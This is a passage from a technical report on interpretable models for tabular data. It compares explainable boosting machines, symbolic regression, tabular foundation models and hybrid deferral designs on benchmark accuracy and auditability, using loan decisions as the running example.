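| Probability of default | 14.2% | 10.0% |

The probability in the first column is 1 / (1 + e^1.80) = 1 / 7.05, or 14.2%. With a limit of 12%, the lender refuses the applicant at 45% but would accept them at 39%. An auditor can see that debt raised the risk more than anything else, and can check the 39% case by replacing two numbers.

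A score of +0.55 multiplies every applicant's odds of default by e^0.55, or 1.73, but its effect in percentage points depends on the model's other terms. For example, it raises a 10% risk to 16% and a 50% risk to 63%.

### Where the curves stop being readable

An EBM gives every input a curve, whether or not the input is useful, so a table with many columns produces a very long model. By default, the software also adds three pair terms per input when the outcome is yes or no. A lender with 20 inputs would get 20 curves and 60 heatmaps. According to InterpretML's guidance, 25 to 50 pair terms per input seem best for performance when the outcome is numerical, but would usually be too many to interpret. Its developers therefore acknowledge a trade-off between accuracy and readability within this one family of models.

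Greenwell, Dahlmann and Dhoble (2023), in *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity*, showed how to shorten such a model. They fitted an EBM to records of 1,822 patients with the nerve disease ALS to predict how fast the disease would progress. The model had 369 inputs and 379 terms. They then gave each term a weight and fitted the weights with LASSO, a method that penalises the total size of the weights and sets many of them to zero. This left only 19 terms, and the error hardly changed. The comparison slightly favours the shorter model, because they chose the strength of the penalty on the same test data that they used to report the error. They recommend a final check on separate data.

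Even the short model is hard to read. Ten of its 19 terms are heatmaps that pair Onset.Delta, the time since symptoms began, with another input. LASSO removed the curve for Onset.Delta alone, so a reader would have to combine ten heatmaps to learn how the time since onset affects a prediction. One of them pairs it with "meansquares.slope.weight", a summary of changes in the patient's weight. Anyone can look up this input's score, but a doctor probably couldn't say what a high value means or notice if it was wrong. Lipton makes this complaint about heavily engineered inputs, and no restriction on the shape of the model can fix the problem.

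Pair terms cause trouble in small models too. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives an example from bike rentals, where an EBM spread the effect of the hour over one curve and seven heatmaps. Moving from 8 am to 10 am on a working day lowered its prediction by between 257 and 430 rentals in most cases, depending on the other inputs. The paper proposes CALM, which draws several curves for the same input and uses simple conditions to choose between them. For instance, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off, so the same move on a working day always lowers CALM's prediction by 353 rentals.

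A program fits a CALM by first training a black box and looking for inputs whose effect varies from case to case. It splits the cases by simple tests until the effect is steadier within each group, and keeps only the splits that help to reproduce the black box's predictions. Then it fits the final curves to the real data and discards the black box. The splits added an average of about eight curves to a plain GAM, while EBMs needed 14 or 15 heatmaps. Across 24 data sets, CALM was never less accurate than a plain GAM, but it was less accurate than the EBM with pairs on 11.

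A CALM curve doesn't always show the full effect of changing a feature. The bike model switches to a different temperature curve between 6 and 7 am, so moving the hour across that line changes the prediction by 36 to 334 rentals more than the hour's curve shows. The plots mark such places with a dotted line and an arrow. In an online study, 25 people answered only 54% of questions about the hour correctly with CALM's curves, compared with 34% with an EBM's curve and heatmaps. The researchers did not balance the order or the data sets between the two conditions, so practice may explain part of the gap.

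A curve can also be too jagged to check against what experts know. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) calls EBMs transparent but adds that their explanations may not be justifiable from expert knowledge of the field. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, makes the same complaint and forces every term to be a single smooth hill or valley over two inputs. Three such terms were enough to model who survived the Titanic. One raised the score for women in first class, another lowered it for adults in third class, and the third raised it slightly for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, the terms added up to −0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 ≈ −1.92, a 13% chance of survival.

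Koike's larger models use 15 shapes, and on five of six data sets they were less accurate than an EBM with pairs. Training also depends on its random starting point, so Koike ran it ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error. A different run might have produced different hills. Koike judges the plots by eye and reports no test with readers, so the idea that people understand them better is plausible but untested.

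An EBM stores a separate score for missing values, and InterpretML's documentation warns that the plots do not show it. In the tutorial's toy example, this score was 12.6, larger in magnitude than any score on the same plot, so an auditor who looked only at the plots would miss the most influential score for that input. The documentation suggests reading the score from the table, or recoding missing values as an extreme number such as −1000 so that they appear on the graph.

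*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) avoids a hidden score by building the curves from threshold rules. When the outcome is a category, each numerical input gets at most one low and one high cut-off, and a statistical test determines which to keep. In records of patients with liver disease, one rule was "bilirubin at or above 5.94". Of the 62 patients who met it, 58% had the most advanced stage, compared with 35% of all patients. By default, a blank field triggers no rule, so it adds nothing to the score.

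When Zhao and Welsch deleted half of the inputs at random, AUC fell by an average of 0.039 for FlagGAM and 0.052 for an EBM without pairs. But FlagGAM had started lower, and the two ended up within 0.01 of each other on all three data sets. The rule for blanks can also cause a problem in lending, because if a high debt adds to the risk and a blank adds nothing, an applicant with a high debt does better by leaving the field empty.

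None of these variants solves the problem of correlated inputs. Suppose a table contains total debt and monthly repayments, which rise and fall together almost perfectly. For a heavily indebted applicant, a model could give +0.6 for debt and 0 for repayments, or +0.3 for each, or +1.0 for debt and −0.4 for repayments. The total is +0.6 every time, so accuracy is the same, but an auditor would read three different rules. In the last one, high repayments seem to lower the risk. The three models' predictions differ only for people who break the pattern, such as someone with a large debt and small repayments, and the data contain few of them.

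Nori and colleagues fit the inputs in turn partly for this reason, since small alternating steps tend to share an effect between correlated inputs. This is a sensible convention, but it doesn't reveal which input matters. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* page, the software has not alternated strictly by default since February 2024, and this may alter the curves. An auditor who refits a model on the same data with a different version could therefore see different curves. Koike leaves the problem of correlated inputs, which statisticians call concurvity, to future work.

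### Formulas

Symbolic regression searches, without a fixed template, through formulas made of inputs, constants and whatever operations the user allows, such as addition, division and logarithms. The best-known program is PySR, by Miles Cranmer. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* classes these formulas as simulatable, like decision trees, but EBMs as only decomposable.

PySR searches for formulas by a kind of artificial evolution. It starts with many short random formulas, picks the better ones from small groups and alters them by swapping an operation, adding or cutting a part, or combining two formulas. It also simplifies formulas and tunes their constants. It measures a formula's length by counting every input, constant and operation, so "0.3 × debt + 0.1 × missed payments" has a length of 7. It returns the most accurate formula it found at each length.

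The user can pick any formula from the list, but PySR also suggests one by comparing how much each extra symbol reduces the error. Suppose the best formulas of length 3, 7 and 15 have errors of 0.40, 0.22 and 0.21. The logarithm of the error falls by about 0.15 per symbol from length 3 to 7, but by only 0.006 per symbol from 7 to 15, so the formula of length 7 is the natural choice.

A short formula can be easy to calculate but hard to understand. One example is debt × missed payments / (years in job + debt), which also has a length of 7. The effect of debt now depends on both other inputs, and the denominator adds a share of income to a number of years. An EBM with hundreds of terms has the opposite problem, because each term makes sense but nobody can keep them all in mind at once.

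The search is random, so a second run may return a different formula with the same error. It also lacks the lower bounds that GOSDT and RiskSLIM use, so it cannot prove that no better formula exists. An auditor should ask for the whole list of formulas, to see how much accuracy each extra symbol added, and for several runs, to see whether the chosen formula recurs.

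## Benchmark results on tabular data

A benchmark fits several kinds of model to the same collection of data sets and compares their errors on held-out cases. Unlike a theorem, it can show how often an interpretable model comes close to the best black box on real tables. Rudin and colleagues expect close results on nearly all tabular data. Published comparisons support this for yes-no outcomes when the black box is a boosted ensemble. The gap is wider for numerical outcomes. It is wider still against tabular foundation models, a kind of neural network that had moved to the top of the rankings by October 2026.

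### Additive models against boosted trees

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of generalized additive model (GAM) with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular data sets. They searched widely for good settings and used cross-validation, which took 68,500 model runs. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability on tabular data. Their study grew out of *GAM(E) Changer or Not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022), in which an overlapping team tested five GAMs on twelve data sets.

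Because of the word "strict", that conclusion means only that the trade-off isn't universal, and 20 well-tuned comparisons are good evidence for that. But a lender also needs to know how often an accuracy gap appears and how big it is.

For yes-no outcomes, the accuracy gap between interpretable and black-box models can be tiny. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports average AUCs on 24 real data sets of 0.9094 for LightGBM, 0.9080 for interpretable EBMs and 0.9079 for XGBoost. LightGBM and XGBoost both fit boosted trees. In lending, for example, a gap of 0.0014 means that out of 10,000 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, LightGBM ranks about 14 more correctly than an EBM does. Few lenders would set a margin so strict that an EBM failed it. The paper's main proposal is a model with a fixed complexity budget. Its two versions, built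 to be shorter than the full-length EBMs, trailed all three leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points across all the data sets tested.

Additive models have more trouble with numerical outcomes than with classification. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, XGBoost beat a plain GAM on 5 of 10 classification data sets and on 12 of 14 data sets with numerical outcomes. On those 14, CALM, the paper's model with conditional curves, closed a median of 37% of the gap between the GAM and XGBoost but still lost to XGBoost on 11.

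Pair terms don't remove the problem either. *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (2026) introduces MJBoost, a boosted model whose terms can combine more than two inputs. On the 35 tasks of the OpenML-CTR23 regression benchmark, MJBoost had a lower error than EBMs on 21, tied on 12 and had a higher error on 2. Its error was 29.1% lower on average. Some of the largest gains came where several inputs act jointly, as in data on a ship's propulsion plant. Those data come from a simulator, so they contain almost no noise, and the result fits Rudin's view that simple models do best on noisy data. However, nobody can draw an MJBoost term with three or more inputs as a single curve or heatmap.

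Some earlier work on GAMs looked only at classification. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), for instance, compared models on ten data sets, all with yes-no outcomes and six from healthcare. Such results may apply to predicting whether a borrower will default but be a poor guide to predicting how much money a lender will recover.

### Interpretable models against one another

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses 216 data sets to compare sixteen model entries, nine for numerical outcomes and seven for yes-no outcomes. The entries include EBMs, symbolic regression, GOSDT's sparse trees, ordinary decision trees and linear models. The study doesn't test boosted ensembles or other standard black boxes, so it can't show that interpretable models match black-box accuracy. It only cites Kruschel and colleagues on that question.

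The results show that a lender can often know in advance which readable model to use for numerical outcomes. EBMs and symbolic regression led consistently, and measurable features of a data set, such as how close its pattern is to a straight line, helped predict which model would do better. For yes-no outcomes, the order changed from one data set to the next, and none of the measured features predicted it reliably, so a lender predicting defaults should fit several kinds of readable model. The order would shift like this if many different models fit such data about equally well, but it would look the same if all of them were less accurate than a black box.

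Two of the study's design choices affect what its results mean for lending. The study removed columns with more than 30% of their values missing, then deleted every row that still had a missing value. Real loan files have many missing values, and an EBM can give a missing value its own score, so deleting them removed one of the EBM's advantages. The study also counts k-nearest neighbours as interpretable. That method predicts from the most similar past cases, which are easy to look up, but it has no rule that an auditor could read in full.

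### How TabArena rates models

Static benchmarks soon go out of date, so Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up *TabArena*, a public leaderboard that accepts new models. They examined 1,053 data sets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51, which have between 500 and 250,000 training rows. They dropped duplicates, images stored as tables, data sets whose outcomes were computed by a formula, and data sets that can't fairly be split at random, such as records ordered in time.

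To give every model a fair chance, the benchmark runs most models with their default settings and with 200 random alternatives, for up to an hour per setting on each training split. Where possible, each model's developers helped choose the range of settings, and EBM's developers supplied theirs. A model can appear on the leaderboard up to three times: with default settings, with the settings that did best in validation ("tuned"), and as a weighted average of models with different settings ("tuned and ensembled").

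The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. On each data set, the model with the lower error beats the other. If one model is rated d points above another, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model rated 100 points above another wins on 64% of data sets, and one rated 400 points above wins on 91%. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition.

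*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the full standings as of October 2026, with 99 entries. The table below lists some of them, all tuned and ensembled except Kumo-Tabular, which runs with default settings. The win rates follow from the formula.

| Model | Place | Elo, all 51 data sets | Expected wins against EBM | Elo, 38 classification | Elo, 13 regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
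| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1 | 1,957 | 98% | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 25 | 1,411 | 71% | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| xRFM | 41 | 1,336 | 62% | 1,322 | 1,495 |
| EBM | 58 | 1,254 | – | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Random forest | 74 | 1,173 | 39% | 1,185 | 1,183 |
| Linear model | 94 | 988 | 18% | 1,070 | 435 |

EBMs now rank above the random forest, which Breiman graded A+ for prediction in 2001, but only because of their classification results. An EBM should beat LightGBM on 34% of classification data sets and 11% of regression ones. The regression figure is much less certain, because it is based on 13 data sets and the EBM's error bar extends 190 points below its rating. Linear models do badly overall, and in regression they are far behind every other model in the table.

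xRFM ranks between EBMs and LightGBM, and its developers also describe it as interpretable. It divides the cases with a tree and then fits a kernel machine in each leaf, which predicts from a new case's similarity to stored training cases. It can report which inputs influenced those similarities most. That helps an auditor know where to look, but it is a summary of the rule and not the rule itself, so under the definitions used here xRFM is closer to a black box than to an EBM.

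### From ratings to errors

An Elo rating depends on how often a model wins, not on the margin. The leaderboard's second measure, improvability, accounts for the margin. It is the percentage by which the best entry's error on a data set is lower than the model's, averaged over all data sets. If a model's error is 10 and the best entry's is 8, the model's improvability on that data set is 20%. In classification, the average is 22.1% for EBMs and 19.3% for LightGBM.

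Suppose an EBM has an AUC of 0.900 on a loan table, so its error, measured as 1 − AUC, is 0.100. If the averages held for this table, the best entry would have an error of 0.078 and LightGBM would have an error of 0.097, or an AUC of 0.903. This is only a rough guide, because individual tables differ from the average and the figures also include data sets with more than two classes, but it shows how a model can lose two times out of three by a margin that hardly matters. For numerical outcomes, the same calculation gives LightGBM an error about 6.5% lower than the EBM's. If the EBM's typical error in predicting a loss were $10,000, LightGBM's would be about $9,350.

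Much of LightGBM's lead comes from tuning and ensembling. With default settings, EBMs are rated 1,192, LightGBM 1,184 and XGBoost 1,209, which is practically a tie. Tuning and ensembling add 227 points to LightGBM but only 63 to EBMs. A researcher who ran all three programs with default settings could correctly report that the interpretable model was just as accurate, but a lender with a good data science team would find LightGBM more accurate after tuning and ensembling. CatBoost, a third boosted-tree program, already scores 1,361 with its default settings.

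Ensembling also affects what an auditor can read. Even with default settings, TabArena's EBM entry averages eight EBMs fitted to different parts of the data. For a numerical outcome, the average is still a sum of curves and heatmaps, though perhaps a longer one. For a yes-no outcome, an EBM's curves and heatmaps add up to log-odds, so a program that averages probabilities usually produces predictions that no single set of them can reproduce. If two EBMs predict a 10% and a 30% chance of default, for example, the average probability is 20%, but averaging their log-odds gives 17.9%. A lender who wants one readable EBM has to measure its accuracy separately, and that accuracy may be lower than the leaderboard suggests.

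### The comparator has moved

When Erickson and colleagues launched TabArena, three of its 16 models were tabular foundation models. They did best on small data sets, while boosted trees remained strong contenders overall. By October 2026, foundation models held the top 19 places. LightGBM, the highest-placed boosted-tree entry, is expected to beat Kumo-Tabular on only about 4% of data sets, and an EBM on fewer than 2%.

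Developers train a tabular foundation model once, on a huge number of tables, often mostly or entirely artificial. A lender, for example, then gives it past loans with known outcomes, together with new applications. The model compares the new rows with the old ones and predicts their outcomes without further training. One family of these models shows how fast they have improved. TabPFN-v2, which was in the 2025 launch, has a rating of 1,246, about the same as an EBM, and its successor TabPFN-3.5 has 1,859. Part of that difference comes from the older model's limit of 10,000 training rows, because the full leaderboard has to fill in results for data sets that a model can't handle.

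Kruschel and colleagues finished their comparison in September 2024, before any of the current leading models existed. Their conclusion, even if true of the models they tested, is therefore weak evidence about the best black box available now. In the loan example, the same rough calculation that gave the EBM an AUC of 0.900 and LightGBM 0.903 would give Kumo-Tabular about 0.917. A lender who had decided beforehand to lose up to 0.01 in AUC would accept the EBM over LightGBM but not over Kumo-Tabular. Some researchers have responded by building interpretable models on top of foundation models, an approach covered with the experiments on hybrids.

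Foundation models are also harder to audit than boosted trees. TabAbax, which Cheng and colleagues introduce, is fairly small, with about 29 million parameters. To replay one of its decisions, an auditor needs the usual records plus every past loan the lender supplied with the request, because those rows take the place of training. Cheng and colleagues warn that mislabelled or outdated rows can worsen predictions without any visible sign.

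TabAbax's developers filtered out training tables whose outcomes were too hard to predict, and they acknowledge that the model may do worse on real data with a weak signal and a lot of noise. Loan defaults are that kind of data, so it is uncertain whether a 0.017 lead in AUC, averaged over many subjects, would hold up on a bank's own records.

### Where boosted trees still win

Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports results from TabBench V2, a benchmark of 189 classification tasks by the French company NeuralkAI. The newest foundation models won on about 83% of the tasks, measured by accuracy. Boosted trees tended to do better on tables with yes-no outcomes and more than about 44,000 rows, and on smaller tables where more than about 15% of the columns hold categories, such as region or type of job. Ordinary neural networks tuned to the task often did best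 on large tables with many classes or very uneven class sizes.

Many lenders' tables fit the description for boosted trees. The UK bank that Hand studied had 92,258 borrowers and a yes-no outcome, so by this rule of thumb its most accurate black box would be a boosted ensemble, and an interpretable model would need to come close to LightGBM to support a claim of matching accuracy. The rule may not last long, though. Mindful Modeler notes that as recently as December 2025, the sensible advice was to use foundation models only for very small data sets. TabBench V2 also stops at 150,000 rows, so it doesn't cover the largest lenders.

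Trees also come closer to the leading model on data that resemble lending in another way. Lenders always train on past loans and predict future ones, whereas TabArena only includes tables that researchers can split at random. A related suite, BeyondArena, has 142 data sets, including some ordered in time and some where records from the same group must stay together. Cheng and colleagues' published standings imply that its leader would beat LightGBM on 83% of data sets, compared with 96% for the leader on TabArena. The two boards have different entrants, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. None of BeyondArena's 41 entries is an EBM, so the suite can't show whether a readable model loses less accuracy than a black box as customers change, which was Hand's main argument for simple models.

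### What an average rank hides

Two ways of averaging the same results can rank models differently, so sellers of competing models can each quote a correct figure that favors their own. On the regression benchmark with 35 tasks, LightGBM had a better mean rank than MJBoost (1.49 against 1.80) and was significantly more accurate on 12 tasks, against 10 for MJBoost. But MJBoost's average error, measured as a geometric mean of error ratios, was 13.2% lower. A few extreme tasks can dominate this average. A model with 99% lower error on one task and equal error on the other 34 would have a 12% lower average error.

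The choice of data sets matters just as much. The comparison that put LightGBM slightly ahead of EBMs on 24 real data sets also included 16 artificial ones. On the artificial data sets, EBMs had an average AUC of 0.9350, against 0.9301 for the better of the two boosted-tree programs. EBMs had the best mean rank across all 40 data sets, 2.75 against 2.80 for LightGBM, so they came first only when the artificial data were included. Only 8 of the 35 tasks in the collection behind the MJBoost result meet Erickson and colleagues' criteria for a benchmark of this kind.

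A model that does poorly on average can still be among the best on some tables. On BeyondArena, tuned and ensembled linear models have an average rank of 31.0 out of 41, worse than the random forest's 29.2. But their harmonic mean rank, which gives more weight to high placements, is 18.5, better than the forest's 23.2. The linear models must finish near the top on some data sets and near the bottom on many others. A lender whose table suits a linear model would lose very little accuracy by using one, but could not learn this from the leaderboard.

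Benchmarks hold the data fixed, so their scores don't reflect how a readable model can help people correct the data, as happened on New York's power grid. The scores also don't account for an EBM needing hundreds of heatmaps to reach its result.

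## Experiments that combine a simple model with a black box

A lender whose readable model is less accurate than the best black box can combine the two. It can let small trees decide the easy applications and send the rest to the black box, or it can use a black box to help fit a simple rule for each applicant and let that rule make the decision. In published experiments, both designs recover much of the accuracy that a simple model loses on its own, but an auditor has to check different things in each.

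### Trees that pass on hard cases

The deferral rate of a hybrid is the share of cases that it passes to its black box. In *Multistage Defer Trees*, Heile and colleagues trace hybrids to Tong Wang's 2019 models, which put a set of rules or a linear model in front of an existing black box. In the rule-based version, a case that met a rule got that rule's answer, and the black box decided the rest. Later researchers searched for the best ordered list of rules, penalizing each rule and each deferred case. These hybrids often lost accuracy unless they deferred most cases.

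Heile and colleagues use sparse trees instead, and add a new kind of leaf. An ordinary leaf holds a prediction, while a defer leaf passes the case on. For a single tree T, they try to minimise

τ(|T| − 1) + Σ wᵢ (mistakeᵢ + η × deferᵢ)

Here |T| is the number of leaves, so |T| − 1 is the number of splits, and τ is the penalty for each split. For case i, mistakeᵢ is 1 if the final answer is wrong, whether it came from the tree or the black box, and deferᵢ is 1 if the tree passes the case to the black box. η is the penalty for each deferral. The weights wᵢ all start at 1.

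Suppose 200 loan applicants reach the same leaf, and training minimizes mistakes plus a penalty of τ = 5 for each split and η = 0.05 for each applicant deferred to the black box. Predicting "repay" for all of them makes 50 mistakes, for a total of 50. Deferring them makes 30 mistakes and adds 200 × 0.05 = 10, for a total of 40. One more split would reduce the tree's mistakes to 38 and add 5, for a total of 43. The tree therefore defers, since that gives the lowest total. If η were 0.1, the total for deferring would be 50 and the tree would split instead. A leaf defers only if the black box's error rate on the group is lower than the leaf's own by more than η, so a lender can use η to set how much accuracy it wants in return for giving up a readable decision.

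Deferred applicants can pass through several trees before reaching the black box. The training program first fits XGBoost to all the cases and fits a tree against it. It then gives the deferred cases full weight and the others less, fits a new XGBoost model with those weights, and fits a second tree that can also decide or defer. It repeats this until no deferred cases remain, the deferred group stops shrinking, or it reaches a limit on the number of trees, which was six in the experiments. The last XGBoost model handles the cases that every tree deferred.

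The program keeps the decided cases in the training data because XGBoost could otherwise memorise the few that remain. It would then look better on those cases than it really is, and the trees would defer to it where it had overfitted. A decided case gets the weight

(1 − μ)(1 + distance)^(−γ)

where μ and γ are settings and the distance is the smallest change in the inputs that would make the trees defer the case. The program measures this change in ranks, so a borrower who would have to overtake half of all borrowers on one input has a distance of 0.5. With μ = 0.2 and γ = 2, that borrower's weight is 0.8 / 1.5², or about 0.36.

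### How much accuracy deferral recovers

Heile and colleagues tested the hybrid on 25 data sets with yes-no outcomes and averaged the results over five splits into training and test data. The table compares the hybrid with one near-optimal tree and a tuned XGBoost model on six of these data sets. The hybrid could defer at most 25% of test cases. The Rl data set comes from a machine learning competition.

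| Data set | One tree | Hybrid | XGBoost | Deferral rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 88.93% | 90.99% | 91.01% | 21% |
| Phishing websites | 95.28% | 97.28% | 97.33% | 19% |
| Wine quality | 83.40% | 87.88% | 88.64% | 20% |
| Rl | 76.14% | 79.68% | 82.78% | 14% |
| Credit card default | 81.96% | 81.82% | 82.02% | 7% |
| COMPAS | 67.25% | 66.93% | 67.57% | 12% |

The hybrid closed almost the whole accuracy gap between the tree and XGBoost on the California data, but only about half of it on Rl. On credit card default and COMPAS there was hardly any gap to close, and the hybrid was slightly less accurate than the single tree. These figures measure how often the models' yes-no answers were correct, so they don't show whether the models rank borrowers equally well.

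Rudin's group is most closely associated with denying a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but it also says that a gap remains outside noisy domains, and these results fit that caveat. A single tree did about as well as XGBoost at predicting credit card defaults and rearrests, which are noisy, but made nearly twice as many mistakes as XGBoost at identifying phishing websites, where chance plays a much smaller part.

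When the hybrid deferred about 40% of cases, it came within 2 percentage points of XGBoost on all 25 data sets. The single tree's average was already within 2 points on 17 of them without deferring any cases, so deferral was needed to reach that margin on only eight. Two points can also be a large difference when error rates are low. On the phishing data, XGBoost was wrong 2.7% of the time, so a model 2 points worse would make 75% more mistakes, which is the kind of difference Friedman objected to.

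The hybrid's accuracy also depends on which black box it uses. On data about customers leaving a company, XGBoost was right 95.7% of the time and TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, 97.2%. A hybrid that deferred to TabPFN scored 96.8%. Heile and colleagues tested this hybrid on five data sets with the same 25% limit, and it was within 0.7 points of TabPFN on all of them. The design can therefore stay close to the accuracy of newer black boxes, as long as the lender switches to them.

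### What an auditor can read in a deferring hybrid

The deferral rate doesn't show how large the trees are. On the customer data, Heile and colleagues kept the deferral penalty fixed and varied the penalty for splits. One setting gave trees with about 223 leaves in total, a deferral rate of only 1% and an accuracy of 92.0%. A higher split penalty gave 41 leaves, a deferral rate of 9% and an accuracy of 95.9%. A still higher one gave 8 leaves, a deferral rate of 27% and an accuracy of 95.0%. A seller who quoted only the 1% deferral rate would leave out that the trees were too large for most people to read. An auditor should ask for the number of leaves, the deferral rate and the accuracy of the same version.

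When a tree decides a case, the auditor can read the reason and recompute the decision by hand. Heile and colleagues prove that the trees can be written as an ordered list of rules, with one rule for each leaf that holds a prediction. One of their phishing models has nine rules in three stages and sends a website to XGBoost if no rule applies.

The auditor can read exactly when and why the trees defer a case, but not why the black box then answers as it does. The researchers shrank the phishing model's XGBoost by removing tests that could never matter for deferred websites, but each of those websites still went through almost 2,000 tests on average, so nobody can read the whole rule and recomputing a decision takes a computer. The auditor can replay every case if the lender has kept the inputs, the trees and the final black box. Verifying the output is as hard as for any other loan model.

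The deferred cases also tend to be the ones most worth auditing. Judging by the published error rates, the hybrid made about four-fifths of its mistakes on the fifth of phishing websites that it deferred. On census data about who earns more than $50,000 a year, it deferred 22% of people, who accounted for about half of its mistakes. A company could therefore truthfully say that people can read four out of five of its decisions, even if most of its errors came from the rest.

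A lender can avoid this by using a readable model as the last step. Heile and colleagues tried replacing XGBoost with an EBM, which makes every decision readable, though the auditor then has to read both the trees and the curves. The EBM version was nearly as accurate as the XGBoost version on some data sets but less accurate on others, most clearly bike rentals and phishing.

### A black-box part in every prediction

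An older hybrid divides each prediction instead of the cases. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, add up one curve per input, as in a GAM, and then add a correction from boosted trees:

f(x) = Σ πⱼ(xⱼ) + κ(x)

The πⱼ are the curves and κ is the correction, which can depend on all the inputs together. To measure how much of the model is readable, Wang and colleagues divide the share of variation in the outcome that the curves alone explain by the share that the full model explains. This ratio was about 0.9 on data about Parkinson's symptoms but only 0.2 on data about energy use. On the energy data, a GAM left 83% of the variation unexplained, PIE 45% and XGBoost 42%. PIE was nearly as accurate as XGBoost there because of its black-box correction, which accounted for most of the variation PIE explained.

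An auditor can see how large the correction is in each case, which is more than an ordinary black box offers. But the auditor can't read the full reasoning behind any decision, and a small correction can change the outcome of a close case. If the curves put a loan applicant's risk of default at 11.5% and the correction raised it to 12.5%, a lender with a 12% limit would refuse the loan for a reason nobody could read. Wang and colleagues asked 57 people, mostly students, to rate how easy such predictions were to understand. Ratings were close to those for a linear model when the correction made up 10% of the prediction, and lower when it made up 40%.

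### A linear rule guided by a foundation model

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) describes TICL³, a method that uses a black box, the tabular foundation model TabICLv2, to help fit a separate linear rule for every new case. The linear rule, rather than TabICLv2, makes the final prediction.

TabICLv2 first produces a predicted chance of default and an embedding for each past loan. The embedding is a long list of numbers meant to place similar loans close together. To keep a loan's own outcome from influencing either result, the program divides the loans into five groups and processes each group using only the outcomes of the other four. It then fits one linear model, shared by all applicants, to TabICLv2's predicted chances rather than directly to the defaults.

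When a new application arrives, the program finds the 400 past loans with the most similar embeddings. It fits a second linear model to the differences between TabICLv2's predictions and the shared model's predictions on these loans, counting the most similar loans more heavily. The sum of the two models is the applicant's own rule. Each input contributes the difference between the applicant's value and the average, multiplied by the input's combined weight in the two models. The table shows how this could look for the applicant with debt at 45% of income, leaving out the rescaling of inputs that the real program does.

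| Input | Difference from average | Shared weight | Local correction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | – | – | 0.060 |
| Debt as a share of income | +0.15 | 0.300 | +0.100 | +0.060 |
| Missed payments | +0.6 | 0.050 | −0.020 | +0.018 |
| Years in job | −2 | −0.003 | +0.001 | +0.004 |
| Score | – | – | – | 0.142 |

The contributions add up exactly to the score because they are the terms summed to calculate it, not a post-hoc explanation. They don't always add up to the final probability, because the program clips scores to between 0 and 1 and then rescales them to sum to 1.

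However, an auditor can't tell from the table what would have happened if debt had been 39% of income, and would have to run the whole program again. If the weights stayed the same, the score would fall by 0.06 × 0.4 = 0.024, to 0.118, and the lender would grant the loan. But the lower debt would change the application's embedding, which might change its neighbours and therefore the weights.

An input can also affect the result without appearing in the table. If the 400 most similar loans all went to self-employed people, self-employment might get a weight of zero even though it determined which loans the program used. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and some of their artificial data sets contain an input that switches each case between two rules. They scored how well the inputs with the largest weights matched those that generated each outcome, with 1 being a perfect match.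 TICL³ averaged 0.54 over four tasks, the best result among the interpretable models, but four post-hoc methods applied to TabICLv2 scored higher on every task. Exact weights are therefore a poor guide to which facts about a person drive the outcome. The higher scores don't make the post-hoc explanations more faithful, because the test measures what generated the data, not what a model used.

### Where TICL³ gets its accuracy

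Across 386 combinations of benchmark and data set, TICL³ was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2, and it beat CatBoost in 266. The loss to TabICLv2 is small for a model whose final step is a weighted sum. The win over CatBoost is less informative, because Eisenberg and colleagues limited training to 1,600 rows, where foundation models tend to do well, and ran CatBoost with fixed settings. The EBM in the comparison had no pair terms, so its lower scores don't show what a full EBM could do. On 119 data sets with numerical outcomes, TICL³'s average error was about 7% higher than that of a single TabICLv2 model and 4% lower than CatBoost's.

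The researchers also tested the parts of the model separately on ten data sets. The shared linear model, which an auditor could read once for all applicants, was right only 76.1% of the time. Adding the local correction raised this to 89.9%, and a local model without the shared part reached 90.2%. In about a third of the cases examined, that local model gave every input a weight of zero, so its prediction was a weighted average of TabICLv2's predictions for the neighbours. Most of the gain over the shared model therefore depends on neighbours that the black box selects, and the weights don't show why it selects them.

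TICL³ creates a new rule for every applicant, so an auditor can't read one rule that covers them all. The auditor can easily recompute the last step of a single decision by hand from the published weights, but recomputing the weights requires TabICLv2 and the records of past loans. This looks feasible if the lender keeps those records, since repeated runs on ten data sets gave identical probabilities and weights. As with the deferring trees, the design doesn't make outputs any easier to verify.

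### Predictions as averages of past cases

KernelICL shows the auditor similar past cases instead of weights on inputs. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, built it from TabICL, the predecessor of TabICLv2, by replacing the last layer with a weighted average:

ŷ = Σ wᵢyᵢ

For loans, yᵢ is 1 if past borrower i defaulted and 0 otherwise. The weights wᵢ sum to 1 and are larger for borrowers whose embeddings are more similar to the applicant's. In the simplest version, the five nearest borrowers get equal weight and all others get zero, so if two of the five defaulted, the predicted risk is 40%.

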